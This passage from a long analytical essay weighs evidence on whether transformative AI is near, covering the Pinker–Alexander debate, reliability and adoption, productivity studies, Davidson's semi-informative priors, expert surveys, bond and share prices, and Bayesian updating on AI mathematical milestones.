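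That last argument looks weaker now, partly because of what Pinker himself has admitted. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* (2026), a Chinese news article on his letter, reports that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect companies to release them so recklessly. If companies are reckless, we can't count on them to test a dangerous system properly before they use it.

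Pinker does take bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, points out that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it, but disagree about what sort of thing it is.

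### Alexander's reply

Only Pinker's argument about ability counts against transformative AI as such, and Alexander answered it in an open letter of his own. He says his case requires nothing philosophically dubious. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the process that made it so will also produce GPT-7, GPT-8 and GPT-9. As in his essay on sigmoids, he grants that progress will eventually level off, but he sees no reason to expect this at today's level or just below the human level. Pinker had also doubted earlier improvements that then happened.

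Alexander says this doesn't require intelligence to be a mysterious fluid. People who do well on one kind of mental test will probably do well on others, and psychologists have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cites Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who found that a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to programming. This means that one number per model is enough to roughly reconstruct all its scores.

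Alexander compares Pinker's argument to *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody by Ben Garfinkel and his co-authors which argues that no machine can be larger than a human. The parody says that size has no single meaning, since a snake is long but not tall and a bubble has a large surface but hardly any substance. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person. Alexander grants that AI's abilities are "spiky", far better than people's at some things and worse at others. But if AI keeps improving, he says, it should eventually pass people even at the things it does badly.

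This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that "more intelligent" is meaningless. It does less to establish when AI will surpass people at everything, or what will happen when it does.

The single factor is weaker evidence than it looks that abilities will keep improving together. Shoe size, vocabulary and running speed all rise between the ages of four and fourteen, and age accounts for most of the variation, but it doesn't follow that teaching a child more words would increase their shoe size. The 2024 study by Ruan and his colleagues compared models that differed greatly in size but were trained in broadly similar ways. Companies have since relied much more on letting models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. If that practice helps mathematics more than judgement, progress in one will become a poorer guide to progress in the other. The study also covers only abilities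 measured by scored tests.

Alexander's cruise ship example shows only that some things are plainly bigger than others. Predicting when AI will overtake people at everything also requires knowing how far it has to go and how fast it is improving. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes this complaint about forecasters who rank models as preschoolers or clever high-school students. The ranking is useful for forecasting only if school grades mark distances along a single line, and nobody has shown that they do.

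The word "eventually" leaves the date very uncertain for the same reason. Suppose AI is a fifth as good as people at some ability that an economy can't do without, such as handling unfamiliar physical objects. It will catch up in seven years if its skill doubles every three years, but in 33 years if it improves by 5% a year. Neither case has a ceiling, so Alexander could be right about ceilings and the transformation could still be a generation away.

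Alexander says less about Pinker's other point, that knowledge comes from observation and experiment. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* separates three claims that people often treat as one: that a system is better at a task, that it is generally smarter, and that it is powerful. Alexander has good evidence that newer models are generally smarter. How much power that gives them depends partly on bottlenecks like those Thorstad describes, such as the time experiments take.

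### Can the skill leave mathematics?

AI's skill might stay within mathematics and coding, as Understanding AI suggested, plausibly because a computer can often check answers in those subjects. Such checks greatly increase what an unreliable system can achieve.

If a model has one chance in a thousand of proving a certain theorem on each attempt, and a program such as Lean checks 5,000 attempts, the chance of getting at least one valid proof is over 99%. If the same model answers a foreign policy question correctly just as rarely, 5,000 attempts will produce about five good answers, but no program can pick them out. Checkable answers also help in training, because a model can practise on such problems millions of times and learn from each result.

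Some of the year's results don't fit this explanation perfectly. A single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all of OpenAI's October manuscripts, so the company didn't get them by sifting thousands of attempts at each problem. Those models had become good at producing the right argument early, but they were still working in a subject where practice had been easy to score.

A skill limited to checkable work could still have large effects if that work included AI research. Understanding AI points out that improving a model involves much mathematical optimisation, so a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might also speed up AI research. Research also requires deciding which experiment to run next, and many people expected AI to take longer to acquire this judgement, which researchers call taste.

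Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models had to choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, but a fixed coding agent ran all the experiments, so a model couldn't win just by programming faster. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much out of its computing power as the best human attempt on each task, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, AI would have matched the best human attempts less than four months before it reached 2.3 times their efficiency.

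This is the best evidence so far that AI's skill extends beyond proofs and programs, and it counts against the view that research judgement was out of reach. But the evidence is incomplete, because the organisers had chosen the eight problems and had a way of measuring success on them. METR's researchers found no use for any of the tests that models designed for them. The results may differ because only the first task had a score to aim at. The gap may also close with time, since METR's ratings are improving too.

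### Ability and reliability

The fullest alternative to the forecasts of rapid change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and that its large effects on the economy and society will take decades to appear. By "normal" they mean that people can stay in control of AI and that it will spread as earlier technologies did, not that it is unimportant. They distinguish between what a system can do in a test, how reliably it does it, and how soon organisations change their habits to use it, and they hold that progress in the first may tell us little about the other two.

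One of their examples is a tool that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in Epic's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and wore doctors out with false alarms.

Recent tests suggest that reliability is still a problem for much stronger systems. The coding company Cognition designed *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) to grade an AI's changes to software by whether the project's maintainers would accept them, a stricter standard than whether the program runs. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in a comparison that Anthropic published in November.

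How much time a tool like that saves depends on how long its work takes to check. A change might take a programmer four hours to write and one hour to review. If the AI writes every change and half are good enough, the programmer reviews them all and rewrites the other half, which takes an average of three hours per change and saves a quarter of the time. If 95% were good enough, the average would fall to 72 minutes, a saving of 70%. If each review took two hours, today's AI would save no time. So a modest rise in reliability could affect the economy far more than the ability to prove harder theorems.

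*Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tests models at the opposite extreme of difficulty from the Riemann hypothesis. Its 544 questions are easy for people and were built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as passed only if the model was right on repeated tries and on slightly different versions of it. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from failures to see what was in a picture, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text.

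An average of 86% is better than it sounds, because the exam's questions are designed to make models fail, and people make mistakes on easy questions too. Errors matter most in long jobs. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time, and can't tell when it has made a mistake, completes a 20-step job only 54% of the time. This is one way AI could prove a very hard theorem and still be bad at planning a wedding. A proof checker catches each mistake at once, but a couple may not learn that the caterer has the wrong date until the wedding day.

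These results give no reason to think the problem is permanent. Models from two years ago would have failed the same questions far more often, and a maintainer who now accepts half of an AI's changes may soon accept most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires that reliability improve slowly, or that adoption be slow even when AI is reliable.

### Why adoption might take decades

Their argument for slow adoption relies on history. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but American factories didn't get most of the benefit of electricity until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). At first, factory owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the factory around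 the flow of work. This required new buildings, new training and managers who thought differently.

A law firm or hospital that wants to use AI may face a similar delay, because it has to work out who is responsible for mistakes, which records an AI may read and which staff habits no longer make sense. In dangerous settings, regulators will want evidence that takes time to gather.

The comparison with electricity could fail, however, because an electric motor couldn't help redesign the factory. An AI that does the work of a good manager or engineer could do some of the reorganising itself, and a new company could start without the old habits. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, lists points on which they and the *AI 2027* forecasters agreed. Both groups expected AI to do extremely well on most existing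 tests before long, but thought it might still often fail at mundane human tasks. They also agreed that a strong form of AGI, if developed and deployed in the near future, would not be a normal technology.

The dispute is much narrower than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect effects as large as those of earlier general-purpose technologies, and on some readings that already makes AI transformative. They doubt that a system that can do everything well is close. The mathematical results of 2026 don't contradict them directly, because proving a theorem doesn't require anybody to reorganise anything. But the results make it harder to be confident that such a system is decades away.

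### Productivity and jobs

If AI were already transforming the economy, workers should be producing more, or employers should need fewer of them. The careful studies so far find small or mixed effects, although most tested models much weaker than today's.

In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the original group were about 18% faster with AI, though the uncertainty ranged from 38% faster to 9% slower. By then the experiment was becoming hard to run because some programmers refused to do certain tasks without AI, so the sample probably left out the work on which AI helped most.

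The two trials show why people's impressions of AI are poor evidence in either direction. They also suggest a real improvement within a year, though the confidence interval is too wide to be sure.

Studies of whole labour markets cover an even earlier period. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations that seemed especially exposed to AI, and matched their answers to official pay records. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, the economists could rule out any average effect on pay or hours larger than 1%.

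In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a clearer change in American payroll data. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. The fall was greatest where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Other causes, such as the end of a hiring boom in technology, may explain some of the fall, though the economists compared workers within the same firms to reduce that problem.

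Small effects on the whole economy are roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But somebody who expects transformation within ten years would also have predicted small effects for 2023 and 2024, when AI could do only short tasks and few firms had reorganized their work around it. In 1900, eighteen years after Edison's power station opened, factory output statistics showed little sign of what electricity would later do. So the economic figures so far are little help in choosing between the two views.

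Figures for the next few years should show more clearly whether AI's gains are held back mainly by slow adoption or by the limits of what AI does well. Anthropic's staff use AI as heavily as anyone, and METR found that the company's own progress was speeding up. If adoption is the main obstacle, similar gains should spread slowly to firms that write insurance policies or design bridges. If instead AI is good mainly at work a computer can check, those firms should see little gain even after they reorganise, and software companies will keep pulling away from the rest.

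## How likely the forecast was before the evidence

The brother who began at 5% rose to 34% on news with a likelihood ratio of ten. Someone who began at one in a million would have reached only one in a hundred thousand, and would need five more equally strong, independent pieces of news to reach even odds. No chain of premises or short run of theorems could convince that person that transformative AI is coming. Whether this is sensible depends on whether anyone had good reason to begin so low.

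### What makes a claim extraordinary

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*. If "extraordinary" means improbable beforehand, the maxim follows from Bayes' rule. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 raises a claim with a prior probability of 5% to even odds, while a claim with a prior of one in a million needs a ratio of about a million.

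Ordinary evidence is sometimes strong enough to justify believing something that was very unlikely beforehand. In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, any particular result has a chance of one in 14 million, yet people believe the result when they read it in a newspaper. Even a newspaper that misprints one result in a thousand would almost never misprint it as exactly those six numbers. Arguments and trends can't supply evidence this strong, because persuasive cases for false conclusions are common.

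People also call a claim extraordinary because it is strange or would matter enormously if true, but neither makes it improbable. Astronomers, for example, are nearly certain that a large asteroid will hit the Earth again one day. Transformative AI would be strange and important, but a sceptic who says it is also improbable needs some way of estimating how often such things happen.

### Karnofsky on the "too wild" reaction

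Karnofsky examines several such estimates in *Forecasting transformative AI*. In 2021 he put the chance of AI that could automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

His first reaction to forecasts like these was that they were too wild. He suggests that this reaction usually comes from a simple comparison that makes the claim look improbable. For example, a founder who says her start-up will be the next Google may have arguments that nobody can fault, but there are perhaps millions of start-ups and hardly any become Google. This comparison gives her claim a low prior, so she has to explain what makes her company different.

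One way to judge how likely a forecast about AI was before the evidence is to count centuries. Karnofsky thought there was a 15 to 30% chance that this century would be the most important in history. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If as many lie ahead, the chance that a century picked at random is the most important is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000.

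He replies that this century is unusual even without considering AI. If there is a 10% chance that people will found a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, the chance of it happening in any one of them is about 1 in 1,000. By that measure, his figure is still more than a hundred times too high. But the world economy has also grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and he calculates that it can't keep growing at today's rate for more than about 80 more centuries. At 2% a year, it would by then be about 10^69 times larger, which is roughly the number of atoms in the galaxy.

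These replies reduce the burden of proof but, as Karnofsky admits, don't remove it. However, the forecast requires only a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, not that this be the most important century of all. Two such changes in the 100 centuries since civilisation began give a prior of about 2% per century.

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, counts the same two revolutions but assumes that they become more likely when technology advances faster. On that assumption, the chance of another one is about 1 in 130 in each modern year, or 54% per century. Both figures come from only two events, so neither is very reliable. But someone who calls transformative AI extremely improbable because such revolutions are rare has to explain why a century of rapid invention should count the same as a century of the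 Bronze Age.

Another comparison is with the world economy, which has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries. The AI Karnofsky forecasts might mean growth of 100% a year. If such a change were coming, growth should already be speeding up, and in rich countries it was not. Karnofsky finds this objection reasonable, and it makes him especially sceptical about transformation before 2036. But he replies that growth looks steady only over the last two centuries. Over thousands of years it has mostly accelerated, and a model that extends the acceleration reaches growth of more than 30% a year between 2043 and 2065.

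This extrapolation is weak as a forecast, because von Foerster's population curve was an extrapolation of the same type and it failed. It works better as an answer to the claim that the world never changes that fast. A farmer in 1700 could have made that claim with even better evidence, a thousand years of slow growth, and would soon have been wrong.

### Davidson's calculation

Davidson mainly wanted to work out a prior from as little information about AI as possible. He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort people were putting into it and that nobody had yet succeeded. He asks what that person should have expected in 2021. Success means AGI, which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI could transform the world without meeting this definition,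 so a prior for transformative AI should be somewhat higher.

Davidson begins with Laplace's rule of succession. After 64 years without AGI, the rule puts the chance of success at 1/66 for the next year and 20% for the 16 years to 2036. He rejects these estimates because the rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within their first ten. The result also depends on the unit of time. If each month counts as an attempt, the chance of success within the first ten years becomes 99%.

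He therefore lets the user choose the chance of success in the first year, and calls it 1/N. This is like having seen one success in N imaginary attempts before the work began. After *n* failed years there has been one success in N + *n* attempts, so the chance for the next year is 1/(N + *n*). The chance of failing in all of the next *k* years is a product in which almost everything cancels:

(N+n−1)/(N+n) × (N+n)/(N+n+1) × … × (N+n+k−2)/(N+n+k−1) = (N+n−1)/(N+n+k−1)

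chance of success within k more years = 1 − (N+n−1)/(N+n+k−1)

Davidson's preferred value for N is about 300. With n = 64 and k = 16, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%.

The choice of N matters more than anything else in the calculation. To make it, he considers four reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the one in question. He finds one class most informative: ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, but allows for forgotten failures. The table applies the formula to several of his values of N.

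| Where the value of N comes from | N | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious scientific fields, read optimistically | 50 | 12% | 41% |
| Past transformations of work and society (lowest N he would allow) | 130 | 7.7% | 29% |
| How often mathematicians settle notable conjectures | 170 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Ambitious scientific fields, read conservatively | 300 | 4.2% | 18% |
| Ambitious scientific fields (highest N he would allow) | 3,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

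His other class is technologies that scientists are trying to build now. If they are working on ten transformative ones, a small N for each would mean that several arrive every decade, which doesn't happen. He concludes that N should be at least 100.

The estimates for 2036 differ by a factor of 24, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten would still leave them far apart, raising 0.5% to 5%, 4.2% to 31% and 12% to 59%. So two reasonable people can agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether transformative AI is the likelier outcome. But even the lowest estimate in the table is one in 200. For the probability by 2036 to be as low as one in 10,000, N would have to be about 160,000, so a person in 1956 would have had to expect AGI to take around 160,000 years.

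The 64 years of failure do little to support such pessimism. If the yearly chance starts at 1/300, they lower it only to 1/364. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must be relying mostly on a belief, held before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. Someone could still have good reasons for that belief.

A sceptic might move the starting date instead, since people were looking for ways to save labour long before 1956. If the attempts began in 5000 BC, the chance by 2036 falls to about 0.2%, whatever N is. But this gives a Bronze Age year as much weight as 2020. When Davidson weights each year by how much the world economy grew, the 69 centuries before 1956 count as only 220 modern years, and the chance rises to 2.7% with N at 300.

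Counting effort instead of calendar time raises the estimate further, because researchers and computing power were both growing so fast in 2021 that the next 15 years would contain a large share of all the effort made by 2036. Davidson's central estimates for 2036 are 8% if he counts researchers' work and 15% if he counts computing power. He combines these with the estimate based on calendar time, gives a 10% weight to the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI, and arrives at 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1 to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

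*Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* explains the method on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there calls the method useless because no year of research was a clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability. This is a fair criticism of the idea of repeated trials, but it matters less for the formula, which gives the same chance of continued failure as Lindy's Law with N − 1 years added to the age of AI research. A reader who dislikes imaginary trials can treat N − 1 as the number of years within which success had a 50% chance at the outset. Davidson likewise argues that his results depend on the inputs and hardly at all on the idea of repeated trials.

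The more serious limitation is that the person in isolation, by design, knows nothing about how well AI works. With N at 300, that person would have heard of six more failures by the end of 2026 and lowered their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 to 2.6%, over the same years in which Schubert and Aaronson became convinced. The calculation is only a starting point, because it leaves out everything that AI systems have done.

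### Do such probabilities have any basis?

Narayanan and Kapoor think some probabilities of this sort shouldn't be taken seriously at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they discuss whether governments should use estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and that all three fail in this case.

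The inductive way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by only 20% depending on which group the insurer chooses. Similar cases are harder to identify for political events. Some argue that extinction by AI is so unlike anything in the past that we cannot learn from the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution whether anyone can build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

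The deductive way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory exists for technology and politics. Narayanan and Kapoor consider attempts to build one from the brain's computing power, such as Cotra's, far more tenuous than the asteroid calculation.

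That leaves subjective estimates, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read on the chart.

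A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show whether to believe them about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. To be 95% sure that the first would get the better score, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Some rules also impose an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to guess high.

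Professional forecasters have replied that people who refuse to give numbers are still making a judgement. Officials will still describe a risk as "negligible" or "serious", and readers will interpret those words very differently. Governments also have to plan for other dangers without a good reference class, such as a war that turns nuclear. And a number that many people keep updating can be useful even when nobody can prove it right. In the winter of 2021–22, commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The combined estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February.

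Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the Ukraine example, since they agree that forecasting works for geopolitics, where troops are visible and similar questions come up often. Their argument is strongest for extinction and weaker for transformative AI, which has two rough precedents and will probably follow many smaller events that can test forecasters' accuracy. They say that forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects are more achievable and more useful.

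Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, who must defend their high estimates of the risk because those estimates serve to justify restricting people's freedom. This is a principle about when governments may coerce people, and it gives no information about how probable the event is. Their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk is itself a judgement of probability. A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty should cut both ways.

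If no probability for such an event has a sound basis, then "wildly improbable" has no sound basis either. So this argument can't support starting at one in a million. It supports having no firm starting point, and someone without one has less reason to resist new evidence than someone confident that the event can't happen.

### Expert opinion as a substitute

Many people would rather adopt someone else's initial estimate of how likely transformative AI is than calculate their own. Karnofsky warned in 2021 that no field of experts studied this question. Surveys have mostly gone to AI researchers, who know how to build AI but have no special training in predicting its effects on the world.

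The 2017 survey that Yudkowsky cited had other oddities besides the gap between its dates for all tasks and for all jobs. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked some researchers by what year an event would have a given probability, and others how probable it would be by a given year. The two forms are equivalent, but the answers differed on every such question, and the team averaged them because nobody knew which form was more accurate. Respondents who had taken their first degrees in Asia expected machines to do all tasks within 30 years, and those from North America within 74. Respondents' citation counts and seniority made no difference. Respondents also put the automation of AI research roughly a century away, later than their date for machines doing every task better than people, though those tasks presumably include AI research.

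Later rounds show the same gap between tasks and jobs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. The date for tasks had barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, and then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT was released during that year, but researchers probably learned less about the technology from it than everybody else did. The surveys therefore seem to measure researchers' mood more than a prior they had worked out.

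The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the most current figures, from a panel that answered between 20 April and 11 May. The institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives very roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

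The panel also placed AI on a ten-point scale of technological importance, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave about 32%. This question is close to asking about transformative AI directly, and both estimates are well above the panel's estimate for AGI by nearly the same date. The answers are consistent if AI can match the importance of agriculture while failing the institute's test, or if the panel would be slow to agree that a system had passed. Otherwise the respondents made the same kind of mistake as the researchers of 2016.

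Predictions of what a panel will later agree on can be misinterpreted. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, the report that launched the panel, after readers noticed that it had misdescribed the answers to one such question. The panel's answers are still the best available evidence of what informed people think, and they show that the forecast is not a fringe belief. People who follow the subject closely put the chance of a transformation within 14 years at roughly one in three.

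But the panel that gave 35% already knew about METR's trend and the models of early 2026, so its figure isn't a prior in the sense that Davidson's 8% was. Someone who starts from 35% and raises it because time horizons have been growing is counting the same evidence twice. The theorems AI proved in the autumn are new evidence, because the panel answered before then.

### What prices suggest

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so economists have looked for signs of transformative AI in financial markets. The usual place to look is the real interest rate, which is the return on lending after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should make lenders demand more. In the standard theory:

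real interest rate ≈ impatience + growth × how quickly extra money loses its value to people

If impatience is 1% and the last factor is 1, the interest rate is 3% when growth is 2% a year and 31% when growth is 30%. The model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) produces a rate of about 35% once AI has raised growth to 30%.

Nothing like that has happened, though real rates have risen. The 30-year real rate in the United States was about 1.6% in May 2023. The ten-year real yield was 2.93% on 16 November 2026, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on a German investment site. Some of the rise might reflect expectations about AI, but it could have other causes. Robin Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, attributes high long-term yields to American government deficits. He noted that yields hardly moved when AI shares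 fell sharply in early November, as one would expect if AI had not been holding them up.

Two weeks later the same test gave a different result. Asianet Newsable's *The Weekly Spread* reports that the ten-year yield fell by 0.2 percentage points, to 4.95%, during a week in which investors grew doubtful about AI. The fall is consistent with a link between AI and interest rates, but it could also have come from frightened investors buying government bonds for safety, which lowers yields whatever anyone believes about growth. The Business Times' *Treasuries eye longest rally in five months on haven demand* attributes the fall to this demand for safety, and the generally high level of yields to stubborn inflation and expected Federal Reserve rate rises.

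Studying the days around AI announcements should remove some of this noise. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US yields fell by a total of 1.5 percentage points around the release of major models in 2023 and 2024, the opposite of what the theory predicts if each release made investors expect a transformation. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reproduces this result but finds that yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the typical release of a model that anyone could download. When those releases are included, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero. On this evidence, bond investors either expected nothing dramatic or disagreed about what each release meant.

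The Riemann proof offered another test, this time in a company's share price. Anthropic had been listed for two days when Alpöge announced the proof. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports that the shares, sold at $83, opened at $111.50 on 19 November. They fell 8.5% on Friday the 20th, but not in reaction to the proof, which came out just after trading closed (Marcus 2026, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*). They fell again on Monday, when the Nasdaq index had its best day since April 2025. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* puts Tuesday's close at $81.91, about 8% below Friday's.

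Marcus thinks investors understood the news better than AI enthusiasts did. The proof relied on Alpöge's guidance, Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and business has no equivalent. He quotes Jeremy Kahn as saying that the proof doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return.

His reading is plausible, but other things could also have pushed the shares down. Interest rates were rising, investors were worried about the cost of data centres, and Anthropic's chief executive and president had each just sold more than $280 million of stock. Nobody can say where the price would have been without the proof, but it seems safe to conclude that investors didn't treat it as a reason to expect vast new profits.

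A share price is even weaker evidence of how probable investors think a transformation is. After the fall, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 40 times its past year's sales. If the company would be worth $750 billion in an ordinary future and $30 trillion in one transformed by AI, that price implies a 2.6% chance of transformation, ignoring interest. If it would be worth only $5 trillion in the transformed future, because governments taxed most of the gains or rivals took them, the same price implies about 18%. If AI killed everyone, no shareholder would collect anything, so expecting a catastrophe gives investors almost no reason to bid up the price.

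Traders betting on a narrower question, whether somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028, changed their estimate much more that week. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The traders had put the chance at 5%, and Zvi quotes a report that the price passed 50% within a week, which would require a likelihood ratio of about 19. He thinks 5% was too low and the jump was an overreaction. These traders were using one run of mathematical results to predict another, whereas Anthropic's shareholders had to guess whether the ability would earn money outside mathematics.

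## How far a milestone should change a belief

Suppose an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis this year, and two people agree that this was ten times more likely if transformative AI is coming by 2050 than if it isn't. The first had given the forecast a 1% chance, so her odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%. The second had given it 20%, so his odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or about 71%. Only he now expects transformative AI by 2050. Neither has made a mistake, and arguing about the proof won't settle their disagreement, because it comes from the credences they held beforehand.

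More milestones would bring their beliefs closer together only if each one added new evidence. If Navier–Stokes, the October release and the Riemann proof were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 10, their combined ratio would be 1,000, which would take her from 1% to 91%. But once an AI had solved one Millennium problem, further proofs became likely whether or not AI will transform anything else. If the second and third results had ratios of only 2 and 1.5, the combined ratio would be 30, and she would end at 23%.

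Nobody can look these ratios up, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2017 about the computer victory at Go. If we could watch a thousand Earths go through the same history, we might find that such a victory reliably comes ten years before AGI, but we have seen only one Earth.

### Surprise is not the same as evidence

The Riemann proof came earlier than almost everyone expected. The central estimate on Metaculus was still in the 2040s in July and had moved to 2035 by the time of the proof, as Zvi notes, though some forecasters there rarely update their numbers. Terence Tao had suggested 2050. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anybody would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The forecaster Peter Wildeford posted an answer in which Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Asked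 to explain the error, Claude replied that its worst mistake was failing to treat the question itself as a hint that somebody might already have a proof.

A likelihood ratio compares two probabilities, and both can be tiny. If the proof had a 0.5% chance of arriving this year in a world headed for transformative AI and a 0.05% chance otherwise, the ratio is 10. If the chance was 0.05% in both cases, the ratio is 1. The news would be just as astonishing and would overturn many people's forecasts about mathematics, but it would not be evidence for or against transformative AI.

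People who were shocked by the proof still have to ask how likely it would be in a world where AI becomes superb at mathematics but changes little else. The more probable that world seemed beforehand, the less the proof should raise their belief in transformative AI.

### Why the first feats tend to be the easy ones

Yudkowsky also pointed out a bias in which achievements people see first. We don't know how much intelligence a task requires until something does it. If an AI did something impressive in 1974, the most likely reason is that the task required less intelligence than people had thought, not that AI was very capable in 1974. The first impressive feats are therefore mostly the ones whose difficulty people had overestimated.

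Suppose everyone thinks that ten feats require broad intelligence, but each has an independent 10% chance of being achievable with a narrow trick. An AI with no broad intelligence would then have a 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, chance of achieving at least one of them. Even if a broadly intelligent AI were certain to achieve one, the observation that "AI has done something we thought required intelligence" would favor broad intelligence by a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.65, or about 1.5.

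A success is much stronger evidence if somebody picked out that feat beforehand. A trick would have had only a 10% chance of working on it, so the ratio can be as high as ten. If people had picked out three feats, the chance that a trick works on at least one of them would be 27%, and the ratio would be at most 3.7. An AI with only tricks would manage five or more of the ten feats about once in 600 tries, so a broad run of successes is strong evidence even if nobody named any of them beforehand.

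### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

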